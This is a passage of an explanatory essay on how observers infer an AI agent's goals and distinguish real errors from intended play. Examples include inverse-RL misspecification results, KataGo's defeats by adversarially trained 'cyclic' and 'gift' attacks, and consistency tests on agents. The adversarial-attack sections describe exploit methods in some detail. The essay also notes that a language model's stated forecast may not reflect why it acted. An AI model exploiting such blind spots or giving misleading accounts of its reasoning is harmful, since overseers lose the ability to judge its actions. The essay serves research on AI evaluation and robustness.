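Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. The worst mistake was to assume the agent was perfect when it made random errors. For an agent with no other bias, pursuing the goal inferred this way earned 8.5% of the possible reward, compared with 90.7% under the correct assumption. Like an observer who sets β too high, a program that doesn't allow for random errors has to explain each one as part of the goal.

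The impossibility theorem would lead us to expect the result in the last row, since nothing in the program favoured a sensible division between goal and planner. This version also best predicted what the agents would do when the walls moved. For the perfect agent, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from a near-perfect planner. So an account of an agent's goal can be wrong even if it predicts the agent's behaviour well in new situations.

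Both successful methods need outside information. One uses tasks where the observer already knows the goal, and the other assumes the agent is close to optimal. Both also assume that the agent plans the same way on similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A developer could learn an AI system's habits from games with a known score, but the system may not have the same habits when it runs a company.

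The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For the perfect agent, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known goals recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imprecise planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though the exact calculation did very badly on some of the agents that made random errors.

### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

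No model of an agent's errors will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right goal. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate guessed that an observer who was only slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts delayed rewards would still infer a nearly right goal. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed.

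To see why, suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or take a detour that gains it 990 points at the first step and loses it 1,000 at the second. Other things being equal, it slightly prefers to go straight. The agent values a point one step later at 0.99 of a point now, so the loss exactly cancels the gain, and it goes straight. An observer who thinks the rate is 0.98 counts the later loss as only 980 points, and so concludes that the detour is worth 10 points and that an agent with this goal would take it. When the agent goes straight, the observer rejects the goal it actually has. Larger gains and losses would make the observer's error larger, however close the two rates were.

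The same problem arises if the observer is slightly wrong about how the agent's actions affect the world. In either case, the inferred goal may be about as far from the true one as a randomly chosen goal. This is a particular problem with a superhuman agent, which will often understand the consequences of its actions better than the observer does.

Even with the right model, small errors in the observed policy can lead an observer to infer the wrong goals. An agent that barely prefers A to B behaves almost exactly like one that barely prefers B to A, so an observer who has seen a limited number of choices may confuse the two.

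These are worst cases, and the detour's huge rewards and penalties would be odd in a goal. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible goals might avoid some of the problems, as long as this doesn't exclude the true goal.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too can construct a tiny bias that ruins the inference, but only by placing it on exactly the acts that the observer happens to see. For less contrived biases, they prove that

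average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/*c*) × average gap between the assumed and actual behaviour.

Here *c* is a positive constant that depends on how sharply behaviour responds to changes in the goal. Halving the gap therefore halves the limit on the error. The proof assumes, roughly, that as an outcome becomes more valuable, an act that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. However, Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this assumption fails.

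In simulations where agents underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about nearby rewards, small errors in the assumed model of the agent led to small errors in the inferred goal. Ten people then played Lunar Lander, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of where they were trying to land improved as the assumed model came closer to how they played.

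But in each experiment the observer had only one number to find, such as the position of the landing pad. The proof also assumes that exactly one goal fits the data best. These results are encouraging for an observer who knows what kind of goal an agent has and needs to fill in a value, but they don't help much when the agent may want something nobody has thought of.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which the observer doesn't know how the person weighs one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. If the doctor is deciding well, they regard a missed case as four times as bad as a needless treatment. An observer could not learn this from patients who were obviously ill or obviously healthy. The paper proves that uncertain cases make such preferences easier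 to identify, and can reveal them exactly even when the person doesn't decide optimally. The observer still has to know which two mistakes the person cares about.

### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask the more basic question of whether describing an agent as having a goal helps to explain its behaviour at all. They compare two accounts of an object moving around a grid. In one, the object is an "agent" that mostly takes the shortest route to one of four balloons, with an unknown rate of errors. In the other, it is a "device" that reacts to its last move and whatever is in front of it. They start by giving each account a probability of one half, then update these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

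The odds were about 900 to 1 that the object was an agent when it went straight to a balloon, but they strongly favoured a device when it ran in circles. One object took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. The balloon was hard to reach, so a goal pursued with many errors explained the route much better than simple reactions did.

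Another object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The method strongly favoured the device account when agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but strongly favoured the agent account once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. The method depends on which goals the observer lists, so an object heading for something other than a balloon might well look like a device.

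*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the noisily rational model but chooses whichever β fits best, so the observer doesn't have to assume a level of competence. An agent's score for a goal is how much better the model predicts its acts than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 under the best-fitting model and ln 0.5 = −0.69 under random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

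A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. The observer would still have to decide whether the mouse dislikes cheese or wants it but always goes the wrong way.

The score also favours goals that the observer has tailored to the behaviour. Take the program from the previous section that saves its queen and leaves its knight, and suppose the two situations are equally common. With the usual values of 9 for a queen and 3 for a knight, the goal of keeping its pieces scores 0.11. The goal of keeping only the queen scores 0.35, and the goal of doing exactly what the program does scores the maximum, 0.69. An observer who does not know the goal must supply a set of candidates, and if the set is broad enough, a predictable agent will make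 no errors under the highest-scoring goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead scores a policy by how much more likely it is under a more goal-directed way of generating policies than under a less goal-directed one. The result depends on which two ways the observer picks.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a definition that penalises tailored goals. A policy has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are a goal *U* and a set of beliefs for which every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

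*C*(π′) ≥ *C*(*U*) + *D* + *g*.

Here *C* measures the complexity of a policy or goal, and *D* measures how much information the beliefs add to a standard starting point. A goal is a good explanation if it is simple to state but no simple policy achieves it as well as the agent does. Suppose describing the goal of winning at chess takes 1,000 bits, describing the beliefs takes another 1,000, and the simplest policy that wins as often as the program takes 50,000. The program then scores 48,000 for that goal.

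The degenerate explanations from the impossibility proof do badly on this test. The goal of doing exactly what the program does takes about as many bits to describe as the program's policy, so it scores about zero or less. A goal that values every outcome at zero does badly because the simplest policy achieves it just as well as the program. The goal of losing also does badly, because a very simple policy can lose more often than a program that usually wins.

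Kosoy's definition avoids these goals by assuming that an agent's real goal is one that its policy serves unusually well. An agent that was bad at pursuing its real goal would score low on that goal, and might score higher on something it achieved by accident.

Under this definition, an apparent error also doesn't automatically count as part of the goal. Suppose the program wins nearly every game but keeps giving away its knight in one type of position. The observer can call this an error, or add an exception to the goal that takes, say, 200 bits to describe. The exception raises the program's score only if it makes the simplest policy that does as well as the program more than 200 bits longer.

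## Games and checkable problems, where the goal is known

In an ordinary game of chess or Go, an observer can skip this calculation, because the rules define winning and the program's makers built it to win. The observer can also mostly rule out hidden facts and bad luck as explanations for an odd-looking move or a loss, because both players see the whole board and there are no dice. The move may still be a real error, the result of too little computation, or a good move that the observer has misjudged. For some positions, programmers have proved what the result should be, so the observer doesn't have to rely on anyone's judgement.

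### AlphaGo's odd moves

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

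DeepMind trained AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often gave up points, which looked like careless play to observers who assumed that it wanted to win by as much as possible. Suppose one move should win by 12 points but has a 5% risk of losing, while another should win by 1 point with a 1% risk. AlphaGo should choose the second. If both moves are certain to win, it has no reason to prefer the larger margin.

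We know these moves weren't errors because we know how DeepMind trained the program. We couldn't have told this from the board alone, since a program trained to win by a large margin but bad at endgames might have played the same way.

Move 37 of the second game was harder to judge. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally have played lower, and one commentator took it for a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play gave a professional about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the move, but its search rated the move above the alternatives. AlphaGo won, and professionals who studied the game came to think the move was strong. Neither the win nor their opinion proves that it was, because a program that could beat Lee might have won after a poor move, and nobody can calculate the exact value of a Go position so early in the game.

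In the fourth game, Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre on move 78. AlphaGo answered badly and lost the game. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70% on move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. This was a real error, because professionals later found replies that would have defeated Lee's move, and AlphaGo's forecast was badly wrong. An observer can notice such a drop in the forecast without being a strong player.

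### Positions with a proven value

A chess *tablebase* lists the result under best play of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Programmers build one by working backwards from every checkmate, marking each position from which a player can force a win. Complete tables for seven pieces have existed since 2012. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that a tablebase is always right but covers only a small part of the game, whereas a chess engine can play strong moves in any position but usually can't guarantee that they are correct.

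With a tablebase, an error can be defined exactly as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only makes the win take longer doesn't count. An observer who expected the fastest checkmate would mistake such a move for an error, like the people who judged AlphaGo's moves by points.

Even very strong programs make errors by this standard. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) summarises earlier comparisons of the engine Leela Chess Zero with tablebases. More training and deeper search helped it find more of the best moves, but some endgames with only five pieces were far too hard for even its strongest version. In the board game Awari, which researchers have completely solved, two leading programs previously thought almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

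Some of these errors come from too little computation. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous problem in which White can force checkmate. Stockfish at first rated Black ahead by almost three pawns. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the checkmate takes 30 half-moves (moves by either player), but the engine found the right first move only at a nominal search depth of 37. To save time, it had been searching mostly the lines that looked more promising.

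More computation doesn't always help, though. Husna and Müller tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles that another program could solve exactly. With 100 *visits* (roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move), its stronger network solved about 16 of 22 puzzles in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. As the researchers repeatedly doubled the visits, up to 102,400, the success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one.

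The solver could also rank moves by how much they improved one part of the board. In 345 easier positions, KataGo with 100 visits always chose a move that preserved the best possible result, but it chose the top-ranked move only 74% of the time. An observer who graded it by the ranking would have counted about a quarter of its moves as errors, even though none of them worsened the result.

### The pass attack and the argument about scoring

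Full games of Go rarely contain puzzles with exact solutions, but a program's loss to a player it should beat easily can also reveal an error. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. Each *adversary* played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position, but it couldn't see the network's internal settings.

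The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It controlled one corner and scattered a few stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended in a loss for KataGo.

Most human players would say that KataGo had won. At the end of a game, people normally agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The researchers used Tromp–Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computers, under which stones still on the board count as alive. The adversary's doomed stones therefore stopped KataGo from scoring the territory around them. Some people argued that KataGo had learned, or been set up, to play under human rules, in which case passing was reasonable.

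Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo lost under the rules "it was both trained and configured to use". They had turned off its optional features for human-style play. KataGo had trained under many rule sets, but their version of Tromp–Taylor was used at least as often as any other, and the network receives the current rules as an input. Its search also scores finished games by the actual rules. This is good evidence that passing was an error. The training history is weaker evidence, because a network trained under several rule sets could have learned to ignore the differences between them. But that would also be an error, since the program's task is to win under the rules in force.

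To prevent this attack, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. But the ban created a new weakness. Two neighboring groups can be arranged so that whoever plays there first loses their stones, so both players should leave them alone. In one such position, the normal KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The version with the ban had to play, lost its stones, and would have lost the game by 25.5 points. An observer who didn't know about the ban would have called this move a blunder, but the ban had left the program with no good move.

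### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the version with the ban. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. With 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, KataGo without the ban lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes games that KataGo lost by 97.5 to 189.5 points. In positions from these games, KataGo failed to find the correct move even with a billion visits.

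The scoring rules don't matter here, because KataGo loses the stones before scoring. There is also no sign that KataGo was trying to lose. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before the capture. KataGo uses the estimate to choose its moves, so it isn't just a report that might be dishonest.

The adversary wasn't a better Go player than KataGo either, since it lost to human amateurs who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several strong Go programs in the same way.

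KataGo's mistake in positions with rings is hard to reconcile with Arbital's advice to ordinary chess players that a modern program "will not make any mistake that you can understand as a mistake". An amateur who has seen the trick can understand the mistake and predict it. KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to that amateur in these positions, although it is in most others.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

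In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 visits won all 50 test games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against this version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a transformer. The usual type builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people had suspected that it judged each part of a ring separately and missed the whole.

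| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice with rings | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
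| Transformer program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the version from the nine rounds when that version used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. KataGo also needed fairly little compute to learn to beat any one adversary. But it did not learn to counter such rings in general, so a slightly different one could defeat it again, even though people find the variants about equally easy to handle.

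The "gift" attack in the table exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it could normally take one back, but the *superko* rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes the recapture illegal. The adversary then rescues a group that had looked dead. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when the superko rule did. The rule almost never matters, so the network had apparently not learned when it does. He explained the cyclic attack similarly, saying that rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it trains on too few of them.

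These explanations strengthen the case for an error because they identify what KataGo failed to learn and why. A goal of giving away stones would not by itself explain why KataGo does so in just the positions that its training covered least.

Tseng and colleagues' results cover KataGo networks only up to May 2024, and the program has changed since. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), a set of release notes, lists a setting from April 2025 that makes the program properly examine both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game. In October 2025 the developers added an experimental feature for game analysis. If KataGo finds a move it had overlooked, it can use that discovery when the user returns to an earlier position. KataGo's website announced a new, very strong network in April 2026. The published win rates don't measure how easily a new adversary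 could beat that network, and neither software change is a general fix for blind spots.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the Go program KataGo two games to one, receiving a two-stone handicap in each game. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, this gave him a lead of about 18 points and a 99% chance of winning at the start of the last game. KataGo could have played well and still lost from there, so the result alone doesn't show that it made an error.

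Another report of the match, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026), says that strong players usually avoid a fight when an AI leaves one of its groups undefended, because they assume it has a reply ready. This is sensible against a program that is nearly always right, but players who always reasoned this way would never attack the ring. An observer who assumes very high competence and makes no allowance for blind spots likewise risks missing real errors.

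### When the answer key is wrong

In physics, the observer can be the one who misses something. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 unpublished research problems, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers converted the answers into numbers that would be hard to guess and gave the problems to AI agents that could search the web and write programs.

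OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the people who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

This is strong evidence that Astra was right. The experts knew its answers when they rechecked their work, which might have influenced them, but a corrected calculation is unlikely to produce the same unusual number by accident. The check could have missed an error by Astra, but only if the expert had arrived at the same wrong number.

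Like the physicists' audit in the first section, this check worked because the experts could do the calculations themselves. They could also recognise real errors. Without web search, Astra failed three more problems, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used starting data from a related paper instead of the data given in the question. It didn't make this error without web search, so the paper probably caused it.

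No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for an equation that produces a given curve. The person who set it had started from the equation, while the models had only the curve, and the intended solution relied on a loose reading of some terms in the question. Failing to guess this reading isn't obviously an error in physics. Two other questions left some conventions open, so the researchers accepted more than one answer. Even when a problem has a definite answer, its wording may not fully specify the agent's task.

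In mathematics, an observer can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published a formal proof of that result, so a computer can check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant.

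### Acting outside a game

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's warehouse and stops buying from its cheapest supplier. The agent may have noticed signs that the supplier was about to go bankrupt, or it may have misread an invoice. No tablebase lists the best supplier, and the manager can't replay the year with the old supplier.

KataGo's record gives the manager a reason to investigate even if the agent has been right about everything else. A program can be far better than people on average and still make an error that a beginner could learn to spot. The manager can't use the 97% win rate to estimate how likely such an error is, because the adversary had to steer KataGo into positions that rarely occur in normal games. Outside a game, though, unusual situations arise without an adversary, and a new law or a port strike could put the agent in one that its training hardly covered.

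Comparing the agent's forecasts with the results is also less reliable here than in Go. KataGo chooses its moves partly by its forecast of winning, while a language model can write a forecast that has little to do with why it acted.

Deciding which goal to judge the warehouse agent by is even harder. The argument about KataGo's passing was over one line in the rules, and the researchers could resolve it by checking the program's settings. The warehouse agent could be judged by the manager's instructions, by company policies that may contradict them, or by whatever its training rewarded. Two people could agree on everything the agent did and knew, and still disagree about whether dropping the supplier was an error.

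## Choices that no single goal can explain

A manager who doesn't know which goal to judge the warehouse agent by can still check whether its choices are consistent with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed a consistency rule for shoppers in 1938. Economists now use such rules to find purchases that no single goal could explain, without needing to know beforehand what the shopper wants.

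### Two baskets of fruit

Suppose an agent buys fruit for a canteen. In week one apples cost £1 and pears cost £2, and it buys 2 apples and 8 pears. In week two the prices are swapped, and it buys 8 apples and 2 pears.

| Basket | Cost in week one | Cost in week two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 8 pears | £18 (bought) | £12 |
| 8 apples, 2 pears | £12 | £18 (bought) |

In week one the agent bought the pear basket when it could have had the apple basket and £6 worth of extra fruit, so it seems to prefer the pear basket. In week two it bought the apple basket when it could have had the pear basket and £6 worth of extra fruit, so it seems to prefer the apple basket. No stable ranking of fruit fits both choices. The agent also spent £36 on fruit that would have cost £24 if it had bought each basket in the other week.

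Economists say that a buyer *reveals a preference* for the basket it buys over any other it could have afforded. These preferences can form chains, as when a buyer picks A over B in one week and B over C in another. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out contradictions along any chain. If a chain runs from A to C, the buyer must never buy C when A costs less.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the theorem that Sydney Afriat proved about this in 1967. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. The proof turns the search for a goal into a set of inequalities. For each purchase *t*, we look for a utility level *u_t* and a positive number λ*_t*, roughly the value of an extra pound, such that for every other purchase *s*

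*u_s* − *u_t* ≤ λ*_t* × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of purchase *t* − amount spent on purchase *t*).

For the fruit, this gives *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −6λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −6λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −6(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. The theorem assumes that the buyer would always prefer some slightly different basket. This excludes goals such as valuing everything at zero, under which an agent could buy anything without contradicting itself.

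Afriat also proposed a measure of how bad a violation is, the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). To calculate it, we count a basket as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction *e* of what the buyer spent, and lower *e* until the contradictions disappear. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. In the example, the rejected basket cost 12/18 of the money spent, so the CCEI is 0.67. The *money pump index*, which *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) also describes, measures how much money a trader could in principle extract from a violation, which here is £12 out of £36, or one third.

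These measures can disagree with a count of the errors. The Houtman–Maks index, one of several in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), is the share of choices in the largest set that is consistent. If the agent had also made 98 purchases that were consistent with each other and with either fruit basket, it would score 0.99 on this index, but its CCEI would still be 0.67. A capable agent with one bad blind spot could produce scores like these.

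Some choices are faulty on their own. A *dominated* choice is worse than an available alternative in every respect that matters, such as choosing a lottery ticket with a smaller chance of every prize. Others are faulty only as part of a sequence. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it had for $5. A seller who can take a buyer through such a cycle repeatedly has a *money pump*, which is much like arbitrage in a market.

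### Describing the outcomes more finely

A single goal could easily explain both of the fruit buyer's purchases. The canteen may want to impress its visitors by serving whichever fruit is more expensive, or it may have promised pear tart in week one and apple pie in week two. The purchases contradict each other only if we describe a basket by its apples and pears and leave out the prices and the date.

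The economist Amartya Sen gave examples in which the other options on offer change what a choice means. A polite guest who sees one apple left in the bowl takes nothing, but takes an apple if there are two. The guest's choices are inconsistent if the options are "an apple" and "nothing", but consistent if "the last apple" counts as a separate option. The list of options can also give the chooser information. Someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

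The philosopher John Broome asked how finely we may distinguish outcomes. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because refusing to climb would be cowardly. Maurice's preferences are circular unless staying at home after refusing a climb counts as a different outcome from staying at home without having refused one. But if every such difference counts, nobody can be inconsistent, since no two occasions are exactly alike.

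Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice may be such a difference, while the day of the week normally isn't. This keeps the test usable, but anyone who applies it must decide what it is reasonable to care about. That decision is an assumption about the agent's goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observers can't do without assumptions of this kind. Lamont and Thaler made such an assumption when they classed people who bought Palm shares for the name as irrational.

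For people, we can usually defend such a limit from experience. Defending one is much harder when the agent knows more than we do. If the warehouse agent pays more for the same boxes on Tuesdays, the day may be irrelevant and the agent may be wasting money, or it may have noticed that Tuesday's lorries arrive on time. Andrews suggests limiting consistency tests for language models to a single assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles should agree.

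### Consistency without a goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the redescription argument against a common line of reasoning about advanced AI. That reasoning holds that a very capable agent will avoid money pumps, so it must maximise the expected value of some utility function. It concludes that the agent will therefore pursue goals in the worrying sense, gathering resources and steering the world towards particular outcomes.

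Shah accepted that a superintelligent agent would look consistent to us, but denied that this implies much about its goals. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards exactly what it does, as in the greedy explanation of the chess program, and nobody can drain it of money through a series of trades. The same is true of a program that always picks the option labelled "A". Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function of this kind, so we can't predict an agent's behaviour just from knowing that it maximises one.

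Grace replies that an argument can matter without ruling anything out, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. Grace also argues that consistency depends on what the agent prefers, so an agent isn't consistent just because an observer can invent a goal that fits its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying sitting there, and the couple in the other can't agree on where to go. Both cars are standing still, but we should expect the second to move once the couple agree.

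In the same way, the assistant that bought the gym membership might be pursuing that exact sequence of payments. But if it really wants its owner to have both a gym and more money, it has a reason to make its choices more consistent. Grace expects such an agent to end up with preferences close to its original ones. An agent that would trade a red ball for anything between 10 and 15 blue ones will probably settle on about 12, and is unlikely to come to value some strange sequence of trades. It would then pursue its goals more effectively, because fewer of its efforts would cancel out. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure towards consistency is, and that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of it.

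I think Shah is right about what an observer can conclude from consistent behaviour alone. Grace's reply is about what happens inside the agent, and an observer of a new AI system usually doesn't know what the system really prefers. But her argument also implies that an agent whose choices conflict with its own preferences should want to change those choices when it notices the conflict, while an agent that meant what it did should not. An observer can check this.

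### Showing people their own violations

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, had this experience himself. One of his axioms, the *sure-thing principle*, requires us to ignore anything that will be the same whichever option we choose. Maurice Allais, a French economist, devised choices that lead many people to break it. In a common version there are 100 numbered tickets and we draw one:

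| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| First choice, risky | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| Second choice, safe | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, risky | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Yet the two choices differ only in tickets 12 to 100, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option we pick. Savage also broke his own axiom when Allais tested him in 1952. He later changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error."

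Allais thought there had been no error. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to settle the matter by giving 29 people such choices, showing each person an argument for the opposite view, and letting them choose again. Afterwards, the most common pattern was still to break the axiom. The sample was small, though, and the money was imaginary.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, which of six rules they wanted to follow. One was transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. For each rule, participants could let it make a decision for them or decide themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% let the rule decide. To check that people weren't simply agreeing to anything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A, and only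 about 10% accepted.

The participants then chose between lotteries that had led people to make mistakes in earlier research. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, no less often than those who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each violation next to the rule and could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Rule the person had accepted and then broken | Violations | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
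|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Never take a dominated lottery | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence (closely related to Savage's axiom) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposites of the rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online experiment | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online experiment | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

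The rows don't add up to 100% because some people made other changes. In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and one of the six rules usually kept the rule and changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would abandon it after understanding what it implies, and by that definition nearly half of the violations were mistaken lottery choices.

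The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Participants kept half of their dominated choices, although 90% had wanted to avoid such choices and it's hard to think of a reason to want a worse lottery. Some people may not have followed the explanation, and others were probably tired. When people had to pay $1 to make their own decisions, which gave them more conflicts to work through, they left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last.

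### Corrected or persuaded?

A changed answer shows what someone prefers now, but the person may have corrected a mistake, or the experimenter may have talked them into the change. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid persuading people by using neutral wording and making it as easy to drop the rule as to change the choices. They also used opposite rules to measure how far people will go to obey any rule. In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and an opposite rule mostly dropped the rule, so obedience can't explain the whole result.

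The online experiment, with 500 people, is less reassuring. People were exactly as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Those who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%), while those above average did both about equally often. If the changes were corrections, we might expect careful thinkers to make more of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret these results cautiously, and online participants pay less attention, but I don't think revising a choice proves much for this axiom.

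*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both Nielsen and Rehbeck's method and the older method of arguing with people about their choices as kinds of education or "preaching". In a larger version of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, with 147 people and real payments, preaching changed people's choices in both directions. Of the 60 people who had broken Savage's axiom, 32 obeyed it after reading the argument in its favour. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument against it. The share of people who broke the axiom was therefore about 41% both before and after the arguments.

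This design would suit language models, which often change their answers when a user objects. An experimenter who points out an inconsistency and gets a new answer learns little if the model would have changed a consistent answer just as readily. The experimenter should therefore also argue against consistent choices. If the model changes only the inconsistent ones, it's more likely to be correcting errors.

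### Consistency tests on language models

A consistency test means little if an agent could easily pass by chance. When an agent compares three options in pairs, six of the eight possible sets of answers are transitive, so an agent that chooses at random will pass 75% of the time. With seven options, it will pass about once in 400 attempts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests models on seven moral principles by asking which of two violations is worse. It allows for random error by requiring only that each choice agree with a single ranking at least half the time, or some larger share.

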